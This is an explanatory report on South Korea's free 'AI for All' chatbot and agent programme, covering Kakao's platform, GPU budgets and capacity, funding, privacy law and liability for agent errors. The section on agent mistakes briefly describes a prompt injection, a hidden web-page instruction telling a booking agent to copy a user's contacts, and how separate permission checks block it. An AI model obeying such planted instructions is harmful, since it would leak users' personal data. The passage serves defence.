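Kakao plans, develops and operates the service, and LG group companies supply much of what Kakao lacks. LG Uplus handles telephone access, LG AI Research provides models, LG Electronics links the service to household appliances, and LG CNS, an IT services company, connects it to public data and systems, according to *SKT 전화 vs KT 생활서비스 vs 카카오 카톡·…'모두의 AI' 3사3색* (서, 2026). As of September, the partners planned to use two models from Kakao's Kanana family and two from LG's EXAONE family.

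New users will see suggested questions on topics such as welfare benefits and local festivals. Yoo Yong-ha, who leads the product at Kakao, gave the example "tell me which welfare benefits suit me". The user adds where they live and something about their circumstances, and the service uses these details to narrow its guidance, 정 reported in October. Yoo said that people should not need to know which tool to use or to phrase their request perfectly.

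Kakao eventually wants the agent to make the application as well. Some applications will take more than one sitting, because an office needs time to decide or asks for another document. Kim Se-woong, the Kakao vice-president, said that the service would then follow up with a KakaoTalk notification or a text message to help the user complete the process (정 (2026), in *[모두의 AI③] 카카오 "톡하면 AI가 임무 완수하는 완결형 추구⋯10월 시범 서비스"*). This modest feature could matter more than the quality of the conversation, because a pensioner who learns about an allowance but forgets to send the second form does not receive it.

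Kakao already runs an assistant for public services inside KakaoTalk with the interior ministry. This gives it some experience, but it also means Toktok Baksa has to offer something the existing assistant does not.

#### The chat window and the platform behind it

Kakao has separated the chat window from the agent platform behind it. The chat window takes the user's input and displays the reply. The platform identifies what the user needs, chooses an agent or tool, and carries out the task. Kim Se-woong said Kakao first built the service this way to make it easy to attach to KakaoTalk. The same platform could also run behind Government24 or another company's website.

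If it works, a person who never opens KakaoTalk could use the same agents on a government page. Any improvement or repair Kakao made to an agent would reach every window, but so would any fault. Each organisation that put its own window in front of the platform would also depend on Kakao to keep the platform running.

Kakao plans for outside developers to build some of the agents. They can connect and test their tools on PlayMCP, an open platform. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside services. A developer describes in a set format what a tool does and what information it needs. The AI checks this description against the user's request and, if the tool is suitable, sends it the necessary details and uses the result in its reply.

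A small company might keep an up-to-date list of pharmacies open at night and offer a tool that takes a location and a time and returns names and addresses. When someone asks Toktok Baksa where to buy children's fever medicine at 11 p.m., the platform can send the tool the location and time, then use the results to answer. Kakao can do this without collecting the opening hours itself or requiring the company to build a chatbot.

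Kakao plans to link PlayMCP to a marketplace where users choose agents made by start-ups and other outside developers, much as they choose phone apps. This fits a little awkwardly with Yoo's promise that nobody will need to know which tool to use. A marketplace suits people who enjoy browsing, but someone new to AI needs the platform to choose well for them. Kakao will probably have to let some users browse and choose for others, and then explain why it picked one company's agent over another's.

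The quality of a marketplace also depends on which agents its owner admits. The pharmacy tool is harmless if it sees only a location and a time, but an agent that books medical appointments has to handle much more personal data. Kakao says it is preparing checks to stop outside agents from taking personal data without permission or harming users.

Kakao wants to let people create their own agents from 2027, simply by describing them. In Yoo's example, a user asks for an agent that helps book health check-ups. The user and the AI agree on what the agent should do, in what order, and when it must ask for approval. Those approval points would be the most useful part of the design, because they let a user hand over the tedious steps and keep the final decision.

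### What should work on 15 December

Accounts of the launch seem to contradict each other about when the agents will arrive. 최 and 윤 wrote on 26 November that the services would centre on general-purpose chatbots this year and connect specialised agents from next year. Less than a week later, Minister Bae told the Cabinet that agents would accompany the chatbots. The Korea Herald's English report presented this as what the services "will include", which makes the statement sound like a complete list of launch-day features.

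Bae's fuller remarks in Korean, which 송 quoted, are easier to reconcile with the earlier report. In them, Bae allowed for staged development until the end of 2027 and did not specify which agents would be ready on 15 December.

Much of the confusion comes from using the word "agent" for things of very different difficulty. The programme's rules require a public-service agent alongside the chatbot, and the companies have been preparing a first version of it. Kim Ji-hoon said in September that SK Telecom had until the end of the year to prepare a chatbot, a public-service assistant and a few functions that carry out tasks. Kakao said it would begin with a basic chatbot and try to include some agent functions. KT's first version was to focus on answering questions, with more links to its partners' services after the launch, according to 안 (2026), in *KT컨소시엄 17개사 한자리에⋯'모두의 AI' 12월 출시 준비 속도*.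 The specialised agents that follow in 2027, such as one that books seats on KTX high-speed trains, are more demanding.

Advice on public benefits is a basic task of the public-service agent, yet NIPA also lists a benefits agent among its additions for 2027. The most likely explanation is that users will be able to ask about benefits from the start and a more capable agent will follow. In late November the science ministry was still negotiating with other ministries over access to public data, so the agents probably cannot complete many applications yet.

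A person who asks about a childcare allowance on 15 December should therefore expect a clear explanation and a link to the right official page. The agent probably won't file the application, which it can do only if the office concerned has opened its systems. The table lists the companies' undated plans separately because they include several of the companies' most striking examples, such as the restaurant call.

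| Service | Due on 15 December 2026 | Planned for 2027 | Announced without a firm date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.dot All (SK Telecom) | Chatbot; access by phone call and text; first public-service assistant; a few agent functions, not yet named | Further agents in stages | Calls to restaurants, hospitals and offices; 83 kinds of certificate; hospital bookings |
| Ieum Cube (KT) | Answers to everyday questions; property and shopping information; login with a Daum account; personalised reminders and 3D images, if KT keeps to its October plan | More partners from February or March; single login and an agent for office work and coding in the first half of the year | Help with farming and starting a business; direct applications where government systems remain closed |
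| Toktok Baksa (Kakao) | Chatbot in KakaoTalk and on the web; guidance on public services; some agent functions | Agents that users create by describing them | Marketplace for outside agents; links to household appliances; bookings and payments within the chat |
| All three | Chatbots alongside a first, limited set of agent functions | KTX booking and a fuller benefits agent; more public services; complete form possibly by the end of the year | Full connection to government systems |

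## Computing capacity, public money and who pays later

An agent that books a train seat uses far more computing than a chatbot that explains a benefit and links to the right page, so the plans for 2027 depend on how many chips the consortia have. For the launch they share 512 Nvidia B200 GPUs, according to Han and Shin (2026), *Government to Invest 250 Billion Won in 'AI for All' Next Year*, which covers the ministry's 4 September briefing. The press has also reported 512 for each consortium, or 1,536 in total, but that does not fit the July plan. Under that plan, the total would have been 512, with either 256 for each of two operators or 256 for the top-ranked of three operators and 128 for each of the others.

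The ministry does not appear to have said how it divided the chips in the end, or which consortium got the most.

### Capacity at the launch

The ministry estimates that 2,000 B200 chips can serve 10 million people a day, or 5,000 per chip. At that ratio, 512 chips can serve about 2.6 million people a day, and a consortium with 128 of them can serve about 640,000. Each consortium hopes to have 5 million people using its service each month by the end of December. If a quarter of them used it on the same day, that would be 1.25 million people, almost twice what 128 chips could serve.

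The companies have to make up any shortfall. Nam reported in July that operators would have to forecast how many users and queries they would have and match the government's support with their own investment. All three lead firms already run AI services, so they have other computers to draw on, but it is unclear how much capacity each has set aside for AI for All.

Large models also need several chips each. A B200 chip has roughly 180 gigabytes of memory. SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, which take up 688 gigabytes at one byte each. One copy would fill most of the memory of four chips and leave little room for users' conversations, so an operator would more likely run it on a server with eight. A consortium with 128 chips has only 16 such servers for all its models, which is a good reason to send simple questions to a small model.

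### The 2027 budget

In September the government proposed 250 billion won for AI for All in 2027. It would spend about 170 billion renting some 2,000 B200s. Each consortium would receive 10 billion to build its systems and cover the cost of working with other companies. The remaining 50 billion would go into a shared fund to connect agents from outside developers to all three platforms.

AI for All accounts for less than 3% of the 9.42 trillion won that the science ministry requested for AI. The ministry wants to spend 3.85 trillion won, about 15 times the AI for All budget, on 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips to develop more advanced Korean models, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*.

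The government also lists AI for All under the "citizen participation budget", which covers projects that members of the public propose or help to choose. That budget rose to 301 billion won for 2027 from 13.7 billion this year, according to 손 (2026), in *국민참여예산 3010억 '역대 최대'…전국민 AI 활용에 2500억*. AI for All accounts for 83% of the new total and most of the record increase, though the category would still have grown almost fourfold without it.

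Parliament passed the national budget on 2 December by 181 votes to 34. Members cut 6.2 trillion won from the government's proposal and added 10.3 trillion, 조 (2026) reported in *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*. It is not clear whether these changes affected AI for All. The science ministry's total budget was 81.5 billion won higher than proposed. The ministry named AI for All among its priorities for next year, but *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입* (박, 2026) gives no amount for it.

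The ministry's AI total stayed at 9.4 trillion won, which suggests no large change, but that number is rounded, and a cut of 70 billion won to AI for All would not have altered it. The 250 billion won figure is proposed and has not yet been confirmed.

The rent works out at 85 million won per GPU for the year, or about 9,700 won an hour. The Vera Rubin plan comes to 385 million won per chip, about four and a half times a year's rent on a B200. The comparison is rough because the two chips differ and the larger sum may cover other equipment. Renting makes it easier for the government to stop if few people use the services, but it will have to pay the rent again every year if they succeed.

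More than two-thirds of the 250 billion won would go on renting Nvidia chips, which adds to a wider complaint about Korean AI spending. According to *과기정통부, 내년 AI 예산 85% 증액…9.4조 투입해 모델·산업·국민 AI 키운다* (장, 2026), critics of this year's budget said that the more than 2 trillion won for GPUs mainly benefited foreign chipmakers and the few Korean companies able to run very large projects. The usual answer is that Korean companies cannot afford enough computing without the state. That is a reasonable defence of renting chips for a free public service, but the rental does not help small developers, who would have to look to the 50-billion-won fund for outside agents.

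### Whether 2,000 chips are enough

In July it was still unclear who would pay for the tokens. An official at an AI company told Nam that the timetable looked feasible, but that nobody had explained how the service would cover these costs or support itself. Nam added that the programme was aimed at people new to AI, whose conversations could run long. Later answers in a long conversation take more computing because the model has to process everything that came before.

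The ministry answered when it presented the budget in September. Gong Jin-ho, head of its AI policy planning division, said 250 billion won was "sufficient" because it would rent about 2,000 B200s, enough for about 10 million daily users. Gong did not say how much use per person this assumes, but the estimate can be tested.

If each daily user receives ten answers of 500 tokens, that is 5,000 tokens per person. Each chip serves 5,000 people, so it would have to produce 25 million tokens a day, an average of about 290 a second. The Nvidia benchmark that Nam used in July is about 10,000 tokens a second, so the chips would run at about 3% of their tested speed.

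However, more people will use a chatbot at lunchtime or in the evening than at four in the morning. Nam assumed that peak demand is six times the average. The table applies that assumption to several levels of use, each with 10 million daily users and 2,000 chips.

| Tokens per user per day | Average per chip (tokens a second) | At the peak (tokens a second) | Peak as a share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
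| 2,000 (Nam's assumption in July) | 116 | 694 | 7% |
| 5,000 | 289 | 1,736 | 17% |
| 28,800 | 1,667 | 10,000 | 100% |
| 50,000 (ten times as much, for agents) | 2,894 | 17,361 | 174% |

For an ordinary chatbot, the ministry's estimate therefore looks cautious. At Nam's lighter level of use, the same 2,000 chips could in theory serve about 144 million people a day, nearly three times the country's population. Gong's figure is much lower, so the ministry presumably allowed for heavier use, slower models or a large reserve.

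Agents need more computing capacity because they work in steps and produce text at each one, much of which the user never sees. To book a train seat, an agent has to interpret the request, look up the timetable, compare the results, ask the user to choose and then fill in the booking. If agents raised everyone's use to 50,000 tokens a day, the 2,000 chips could serve fewer than 6 million people at peak times, even at the benchmark speed.

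That speed is optimistic for this programme, since several of the Korean models are much larger than the one Nvidia tested. Larger models are usually slower, though not in direct proportion to their size, because many very large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The benchmark also counts only the tokens a model writes, but an agent that reads a long list of flats or a page of benefit rules uses computing power before it writes anything.

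The number of users who could switch from chatbots to agents depends heavily on how fast the models run. At the full benchmark speed, over half of the 10 million users could switch, using ten times the tokens, before peak demand exceeded the chips' capacity. At a fifth of that speed, chosen only as an illustration, the chips could still handle everyone's chatbot questions, but they would reach capacity once about one user in 60 switched to agents.

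Gong's answer is convincing for the chatbot but much weaker for "one agent for every citizen", the ministry's slogan for 2027. Besides using smaller models, operators can serve more people with the same chips by making users wait for long tasks. A user may not mind if an agent takes ten minutes to plan a holiday, and such tasks can wait until after the evening peak in demand.

The cost of each answer also depends on the number of users, because the rent is the same whether a chip is busy or idle. By the same sums, with 10 million daily users at 5,000 tokens each, a million tokens would cost about 9,300 won in rent. With only 1 million users, they would cost ten times as much. The services therefore need enough users to be good value, but they would become slow if too many people used them heavily.

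### Moving chips towards the users

Kim Kyung-man, who heads the ministry's AI policy bureau, said in September that the government was "highly likely" to deal with uneven demand by reallocating chips between the consortia from March 2027, according to how much people use each service. A consortium with many subscribers and high activity would receive more. For example, if the three services had 50%, 30% and 20% of the use, a strictly proportional split of 2,000 chips would give them 1,000, 600 and 400.

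This is a sensible way to avoid paying for idle chips in one data centre while users of another wait for answers. It also gives the companies a reason to keep improving their services after launch. But the first decision would rest on only about two and a half months of public use, when many people will try a new service once out of curiosity.

The effect of the rule will depend on what the ministry counts. If it counts subscribers, companies have an incentive to sign people up whether or not they come back. If it counts tokens, a service that gives long answers appears more heavily used than one that answers briefly. KT could then lose chips because of its token factory, which is meant to do the same work with less computing. Completed tasks would be a better measure of value to the public, but they are harder to define. An agent that helps someone claim an allowance does more for that person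 than one that answers 20 questions about football, even if both use the same number of tokens.

Reallocation could also strengthen whichever service starts ahead. More chips mean faster answers, which attract more users, who justify more chips. Kakao has an obvious head start, since its chief executive, Jeong Shin-ah, says 49 million people use its messenger. SK Telecom's telephone service may be especially useful to older people but will probably attract fewer of them, and a short phone call uses few tokens. The ministry could keep the leading service from pulling further ahead in this way by reserving a minimum number of chips for each service, though Kim did not mention such a minimum.

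Minister Bae said at the same briefing that AI for All would encourage the consortia to work together under one brand instead of competing. That aim will be hard to reconcile with a rule that moves chips from one consortium to another.

### The plan to use Korean chips

Korean chips could eventually reduce the need for Nvidia's. At the September meeting, Baek Jun-ho, the chief executive of FuriosaAI, said the company would do its best to have domestic NPUs produce 70–80% of AI for All's tokens economically. NPUs suit this work because running finished models requires less flexibility than training new ones.

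Baek gave no date for the 75% target, which is probably meant for later than 2027. With 10 million daily users at 5,000 tokens each, the three services would have to produce about 3.5 million tokens a second at the peak. Korean chips would have to produce about 2.6 million of those to reach 75%. If one NPU could produce 2,000 tokens a second, again only an illustration, the consortia would need about 1,300 NPUs. The published breakdown of the 2027 budget lists no separate amount for NPUs. If Korean chips reached 75% next year, the government would be renting 2,000 Nvidia chips to produce the remaining quarter.

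The services still give the chipmakers a useful opportunity, with a large amount of real work from ordinary users. The consortia could start by running small models on NPUs for simple questions, where a fault does little harm, and keep the large models on Nvidia's chips. The NPUs would then handle a high share of the questions but a lower share of the tokens, since the hardest tasks tend to produce the most text. Baek's target is in tokens, so it is harder to meet than one set in questions.

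### Overlap with other public AI services

The National Assembly Budget Office, which analyses government spending plans for parliament, has questioned whether the state is paying for the same thing more than once. It named AI for All, the interior ministry's AI assistant and a planned platform for handling public requests and complaints as similar projects, 서 (2026) reported on 24 November in *[단독] "개발자도 안 뽑히고 사업도 중복"…야당, AI혁신추진단 내년 예산 전액 삭감 추진*. The ministry runs its assistant with Naver and Kakao, so a KakaoTalk user who wants an official certificate may find two state-backed assistants in the same messenger.

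The government's plans could avoid some duplicated work. The science and interior ministries are working with 27 central and local bodies on 46 public AI services, with 31 due this year and 15 next year. They include tax advice, patent searches, personalised health management and electronic certificates. People are supposed to reach them through apps and messengers they already use, and the government wants to connect the results of its existing public AI projects to AI for All. If the tax office builds a good tax adviser that all three chatbots can use, it only has to be built once.

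This deals with duplication in the underlying systems, but users may still wonder which assistant to ask. AI for All also duplicates some work on purpose. The government wanted competition, so three companies are each building a chatbot and a public-service agent. That may be worth the extra cost if it produces better services, but each public service has to work with three platforms. If the rules for a childcare allowance change, one chatbot could show the new rules while another still shows the old ones.

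The opposition has made a similar complaint about a separate, much smaller project. In July the science ministry set up a unit to hire AI developers as civil servants and build public AI services in-house. It advertised 26 posts and accepted 11 people, but four withdrew, so only seven are expected to start. Most of the posts pay under 100 million won a year, less than experienced AI developers can earn at private companies.

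The opposition wanted to remove the unit's entire 2027 operating budget of 6.77 billion won, and on 17 November a parliamentary subcommittee postponed its decision. This money is separate from the 250 billion won for AI for All. The opposition argues that private companies are already doing similar work for the state, an argument that depends partly on AI for All. Kim Jang-gyeom, a People Power Party member of parliament, said the ministry should concentrate on coordinating AI projects across government instead of developing its own.

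The unit's budget is difficult to follow after that. The small Rebuilding Korea Party complained that parliament had sent postponed items to talks that left no written record.

A newer scheme also overlaps with AI for All. From March 2027, the government will spend about 20 billion won on paid generative AI for university students, 안 (2026) reported in *내년 3월부터 대학생 생성형 AI 공동구독…미래대응기금 200억 투입*. Universities will subscribe as a group, which should give them more bargaining power with foreign suppliers. The government's reason is that advanced AI functions now require a paid subscription, so students' access depends on their own money or their university's.

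Subsidising AI subscriptions for students fits poorly with Bae's claim that AI for All nearly matches paid foreign services, since most students would then have little need for the subsidy. Some will need specialised features, such as advanced coding tools, and a government can reasonably pay for both a basic service and a better one for research. But the scheme suggests that officials do not expect AI for All to replace paid AI for demanding users next year.

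### Who pays when the support ends

The 2027 budget covers one year. 최 and 윤 say one of the programme's unsolved problems is finding a business model that can keep the services free after state support ends. The rules allow companies to charge for some advanced functions and show advertising in them, but unlimited use of the chatbot, which is the expensive part, must stay free.

The three companies would find it hard to cover the service's costs by charging for extra functions. The GPU rent for 10 million daily users comes to 17,000 won per person a year, or about 1,400 won a month. That is not much, but few people pay for AI. If 5% of the 10 million paid 5,000 won a month, the companies would collect 30 billion won a year, less than a fifth of the rent. If 9% paid 20,000 won a month, they would collect about 216 billion won, enough for the rent but not the whole 250 billion. About 9% of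 South Korea's generative AI users pay now, so the second case is possible in principle. But these people mostly pay for the world's best models, and AI for All would have to persuade them to pay for extras when the government describes its free service as nearly as good as those models.

The companies could also earn money indirectly. Kakao might take a commission when an agent makes a booking or a payment, and KT's service leads people to its partners' shops. A telecom operator may find a popular assistant worth running at a loss if it keeps customers from switching to a rival. Each of these options gives the company an interest in what the agent recommends, so the agent's advice on hotels, for example, may be less reliable if only some hotels pay a commission.

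A newspaper column, 김 (2026), *[데스크라인]인공지능 예산 유감*, questions whether the government can afford to keep its large AI projects going for long. It calls for more of the existing AI vouchers, which help small firms, start-ups and researchers buy the AI they need. A supplier receives the money only when a customer chooses that supplier, so it gains both income and a reference for future sales.

### Vouchers and the data dividend

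President Lee raised a similar idea for the whole population at the Cabinet meeting on 1 December, and the government is now considering vouchers and a data dividend, according to 이데일리's *'모두의 AI' 15일 출격…바우처·데이터 배당 검토* (2026). The programme will still be free when it launches on 15 December.

Lee opposed free access for two reasons, as 최 (2026) reported in *李 “무료 반대”…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까*. People place little value on free things, so they should pay something even if they get it back, and a company with a guaranteed subsidy has no reason to try hard. Lee wanted a system that charged users without burdening them.

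Companies could charge a subscription and the state could return at least the same amount in local currency, vouchers that people can spend only at shops in their own area. If 10 million people paid 5,000 won a month and the state refunded all of it, the refunds would cost 600 billion won a year, more than twice the programme's proposed budget. The companies would earn the fees and local shops would gain customers. But users would have to pay first and get the refund later, perhaps through another app. People who find apps difficult, whom the programme is meant to help, would be the most likely to give up. The ministry would also have to change the programme's rules, which forbid charging for the basic chatbot.

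Vouchers avoid the need to pay first. They also meet Lee's second objection well, because companies would have to win users to earn the money. The plan to reallocate GPUs already does something similar, though. Only the 10 billion won for each consortium looks like the fixed subsidy Lee criticised, and together these payments make up 12% of the budget.

The voucher would be too small to make most people think carefully about their choice. If the government divided the whole 250 billion won among 51 million residents, each would receive about 4,900 won a year, or some 400 won a month. A larger voucher would need more money or fewer recipients. The government would also have to decide where people could spend it. Limiting it to the three consortia would not help other Korean AI companies, while accepting any Korean service would let start-ups outside the programme compete for the money.

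The data dividend would pay people for using the services. Lee argued that heavy use makes the AI smarter, so the people who provide the data deserve a reward (송). Lee compared them to the fans who helped make the pop group BTS successful and hoped the public would act as testers. Bae suggested a milder version, in which people who agreed to share their activity data would collect points like airline miles. Lee also proposed giving people who study with AI for All points they could convert into local currency (김).

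If companies build more valuable models from people's conversations, it seems fair for those people to share in the gain. Payment could also attract users who would otherwise stay with ChatGPT. But payment based on the amount of use would reward volume even when the data has little value. One careful correction of a wrong answer about pension rules might teach a model more than a million questions about tomorrow's weather. Some people would probably also write programs that ask questions automatically to earn more.

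The state would also have to pay for both the reward and the computing. Even 1,000 won a month for 10 million people would cost 120 billion won a year, almost half of the programme's proposed budget. Paying only for corrections, ratings or completed tests would be cheaper and would probably produce better data. Any version would need clear consent, because people short of money may feel pressure to share more than they would like.

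Both proposals would still need public money, since the state would presumably pay for the vouchers and at least the early dividends. Parliament passed the 2027 budget the day after Lee spoke, so a large scheme would probably need a supplementary budget or have to wait until 2028.

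## Personal data, agents' mistakes and who is responsible

President Lee's data dividend would reward people for conversations that help improve the AI. Many of those conversations will be about football or the weather, but people must also tell the public-service agent about their income, health and family before it can find benefits for them.

### The path of one benefit application

A 66-year-old widow might ask an agent whether she qualifies for the basic pension, a means-tested payment for people aged 65 and over. To get a useful answer, she has to say what she earns, how much she has saved and whether she owns her home. She may also mention things the agent does not need, such as an illness or her son's debts.

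The company running the service stores this conversation. Lee Jong-geun, the science ministry official who answered bidders' questions in July, said the service companies would keep and manage users' data and be responsible for it, 안 reported. Officials said in September that people would probably have to sign up for each service separately. If the widow asks all three services so she can compare their answers, all three companies will have a description of her finances.

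A user's words may also reach other firms, because every operator uses models from other Korean developers. An operator that runs a copy of the model on its own servers can keep the text there. If it uses the developer's API instead, which the rules also allow, the developer receives the text. The companies do not appear to have said which arrangement they use for each model.

The law treats a partner differently depending on what it does with the text. Cho Soo-young, a law professor at Sookmyung Women's University, explained the distinction in a report for the Korea Internet and Security Agency (KISA), which 최 summarised in December. An AI firm that only summarises or answers messages for another company is working on that company's behalf. If it keeps the messages to train its own model, it may count as a third party. The customer must then be told who is receiving the data and why, and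 must consent, unless the law provides another basis. Cho was writing about businesses in general, but the same reasoning should apply to a model developer that answers the widow's question for KT or Kakao.

An AI industry source said in mid-November that the state still had no common standard for how much access privately built agents could have to public data and administrative systems (이, 2026, *전국민 무료 ‘모두의 AI’ 내달 출시*). Public bodies say they cannot open their records wholesale to private AI companies, and each use has to meet the legal conditions for that type of data and purpose. The government planned to set its access policy after the beta.

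Until it does, the widow will probably finish her application on a government website. If KT's service sends her to Government24, she can enter her resident registration number there without giving it to KT. KT would know she had asked about the pension but would not normally learn whether the office approved her claim.

### What the companies may reuse

In July, Lee Jong-geun gave companies two ways to use people's data to improve their services: get the user's consent, or remove or disguise the personal details. The second is harder with a conversation than with a table of names and addresses. Neighbours might still recognise a 66-year-old widow in a named village whose son's fishing business had failed, even if the company deleted her name and telephone number.

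The law is about to give companies a third way to use personal data beyond the purpose for which they collected it. *「개인정보 보호법」 개정안 국회 정무위원회 통과* (2026), a note by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, explains that current law generally bars such use, so companies normally have to anonymise the data or replace identifying details with codes first. AI companies complained that this often makes voices, images and video much less useful for training.

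From 9 March 2027, an amendment will let companies use undisguised personal data to develop AI if they meet certain conditions. Under a draft decree published on 23 November, they would have to appoint a responsible person and delete the data once they no longer needed it, 박 reported. The Personal Information Protection Commission, which enforces the data protection law, would review and vote on each use. Companies developing technology that poses a high risk to privacy would also have to assess that risk beforehand.

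The amendment takes effect less than three months after AI for All opens. SK Telecom's telephone service will handle people's voices, one of the kinds of data the industry wanted the exception to cover. None of the three consortia appears to have said it will apply for it, and the commission could refuse. Still, people who sign up in December should be told whether the companies might later use their conversations in this way.

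The companies also have a financial reason to use the data. TechRadar's *‘Other governments will be watching this closely’* reports that the science ministry expects them to develop revenue models and gave as an example the use of data from prompts, the questions and instructions that people give an AI. This could mean selling a report on how many people in their sixties ask about pensions, which would reveal nothing about the widow, or showing her an advertisement for a loan because she had said that her savings were low.

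John Park, a founding member of technical staff at the American start-up AGI, Inc., told TechRadar that companies should keep benefit applicants' information separate from advertising, commercial profiling and model training. Park also said people should be able to use essential services without agreeing to other uses of their data. Consent means little if an applicant needs the money and sees no other manageable way to apply.

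The ministry does not appear to have answered this objection directly. Its nearest reply came in July, when Lee Jong-geun promised that the government would look closely at how companies used and managed the data, since this is a state project. In September the ministry's AI policy chief, Kim Kyung-man, said the government was being careful about privacy, 안 reported.

AI for All presents itself as a public service, so people can reasonably expect better protection than from a commercial chatbot such as ChatGPT, whose personal versions also use conversations to improve models unless the user turns this off. The widow could apply at a local office instead, but the programme is meant for people who find the usual routes difficult.

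A simple rule would meet most of Park's objection by requiring companies to keep conversations about benefits out of advertising and training unless the user opts in, and to give the same service to people who refuse. Companies would lose some useful data, but it would be the data people have most reason to keep private. The privacy commission's guidance this year goes less far, telling generative AI providers to disclose whether they train on users' input and how users can refuse.

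### When an agent does the wrong thing

People can check a chatbot's answer before they act on it. If it gives the wrong date for a festival, a careful user may catch the mistake by checking the festival's website. But if an agent has already booked a non-refundable room for that weekend, someone has to either persuade the hotel to cancel the booking or accept the loss.

Mistakes in benefit applications can be worse. If an agent enters the wrong income, the widow could lose money she is owed or receive money she later has to repay. The false statement would also be in her name, and she would have to explain to an official that the agent had made it.

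Lee Kyung-nam of Daum, a KT partner, said in October that an AI could make an unwanted booking if it misunderstood the user, and that KT would examine such cases during the beta. 안 reported that KT was still discussing with its partners what authority the agent should have over the final step.

KT's main safeguard for now is to limit what the agent does. Lee Kyung-nam said KT would avoid putting all of a user's identifying details into its service. The AI will provide a form and explain what to write in each part, and the user will fill it in. This reduces the data that could leak and lets the user see every entry before sending it. But people who struggle with forms will still have to do the hardest part, filling them in, themselves.

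Another safeguard is to have the agent ask a person for approval before any step that could cause harm. Kim Byung-pil, a professor at the science university KAIST, surveyed 15 organisations in South Korea and abroad that develop or use AI. The organisations generally required a person to approve payments, changes to personal data, transfers of data to outsiders and changes to an agent's permissions, 최 reported in September.

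Some of the organisations also use a separate system to control what data the model can see, checking every request against fixed permissions. If an agent is booking a hotel and a web page contains a hidden instruction to copy the user's contacts, the model might follow it, but the separate system would block the request because the booking does not require them. Song Kyung-hee, who chairs the privacy commission, similarly said in December that agents should have access only to the minimum information they need to carry out an instruction.

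Approval helps only if people understand what they are approving. They would probably notice a booking for the wrong weekend if a page showed the hotel, dates, price and cancellation terms, but a button marked "Book" does little to help. These details are harder to check over the telephone, as with SK Telecom's service. 윤 (2026), in *무료 AI에서 돈 버는 AI로…'모두의 AI' 사업성 시험대['모두의 AI' 기대와 현실⑤]*, points out that booking errors, payment errors and data leaks remain possible even with consent and a final confirmation.

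The commission plans to publish guidance on agents and personal data in December. In Kim Byung-pil's survey, eight of the 15 organisations said the law was unclear about each party's status and responsibility. Seven were unsure how much of a user's authority an agent could take on, and six did not know how long to keep conversation records and long-term memory. KT needs an answer to the last question soon because it plans to give Ieum Cube a memory.

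### The checks before the launch

In September the government said it would complete a security check before the closed beta. Han and Shin reported that the government would work with the privacy commission, KISA and the AI Safety Institute, the state body that evaluates risks from AI systems. The beta began in October, but it is unclear whether they had finished the check by then, and none of these bodies appears to have published results.

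Some of the work on privacy protection and AI safeguards continued during the beta, which Kim Kyung-man had said would concentrate on safety tests. On 26 November, less than three weeks before the launch, NIPA was still discussing both with the three consortia, according to 최 and 윤.

A short public summary would help people decide how far to trust the services. It could give the number of serious faults testers found, list the ones the companies had fixed, and describe any functions they had postponed because they were not safe enough.

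People have some reason to want more than the companies' assurances. Police recently concluded that false reporting and the disposal of servers after a security breach at KT were deliberate, and sent the case to prosecutors. Song said the commission would consider further penalties once the findings were confirmed, 안 reported. The commission is also waiting for the results of an investigation into LG Uplus, a member of Kakao's consortium that disposed of servers before an official inquiry began. Both companies will help to run AI for All's services, although these cases do not involve the programme.

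The commission announced tougher penalties in July. Companies could face fines of up to 10% of their turnover for serious or repeated breaches, according to 안 (2026), in *개보위, 개인정보 보호체계 '예방 중심' 전환*. The commission also promised lower fines for companies that invest in security beyond their legal duties or report incidents quickly. The lower fines should make companies less likely to hide a breach, provided they believe investigators would find it anyway.

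### What the AI Basic Act requires

The AI Basic Act, South Korea's general law on AI, has been fully in force since January 2026. It requires operators to tell people in advance that a service uses AI and to label what it produces. These duties apply to all three chatbots, whatever the user asks for.

The law sets stricter duties for "high-impact" AI. Operators must manage its risks, be able to explain how it works and keep it under human supervision. There are ten high-impact fields, including healthcare, hiring and public services, according to Haggard's (2026) article for the Korea Economic Institute in Washington, *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*. The law also imposes safety duties on systems that exceed a set computing threshold.

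The high-impact category includes public services, but it is unclear whether the public-service agent falls within it. An operator could argue that its agent only helps with an application and that a public body makes the decision. But if the agent wrongly tells the widow that she does not qualify, she may never apply and no official will see her case, which for her is much the same as a refusal. The ministry does not appear to have said how it classifies the agents.

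The data protection law has a similar gap. Since March 2024, people have had the right to refuse a fully automated decision that seriously affects their rights or duties, or to ask for an explanation, according to a summary by the law firm Hwawoo, *개인정보위, 「자동화된 결정에 대한 조치 기준」 행정예고* (2024). The widow could probably use this right if a computer alone rejected her claim, but it is less certain that she could use it if a chatbot's bad advice stopped her from making one.

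### Who would pay for a loss

These laws mainly try to prevent harm, and someone who loses money would still have to claim damages. At a parliamentary audit on 23 October, the opposition member Kim Jang-gyeom asked who would compensate an older person if the AI gave them wrong instructions for claiming the basic pension. Kim thought it unclear who would be responsible, because each consortium includes several companies and each service uses several models. Citing parliament's research service, Kim added that the state could not easily compensate users directly, although people might expect it to because the programme is official.

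Minister Bae replied that each service has an operator, however many models it uses, and promised to clarify the division of responsibility among the companies, according to 서 and 안 (2026), in *[2026 국감] "모두의 AI 오류 피해 누가 배상하나"*. A user would therefore probably claim against the operator first. The widow could complain to Kakao without finding out whether its own model or LG's had written the answer, and Kakao and LG could settle the cost between themselves.

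People can choose among three AI for All services, and each shows its own name beside the programme's brand. Nik Kairinos, chief executive of the AI testing company RAIDS AI, was therefore mistaken when he told TechRadar that citizens would not have chosen their provider. He also said that many would not know which one they were using. His concerns make more sense for the outside agents that Kakao plans to offer in its marketplace. If one of them charges a user twice for a hotel, Kakao could argue that it only ran the marketplace and that the agent's developer should pay.

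Responsibility would also depend on what the user had approved. If the agent showed the correct dates and price and the user confirmed them, the user would probably have to pay for changing their mind. If the agent then booked different dates, the operator would have a much weaker defence.

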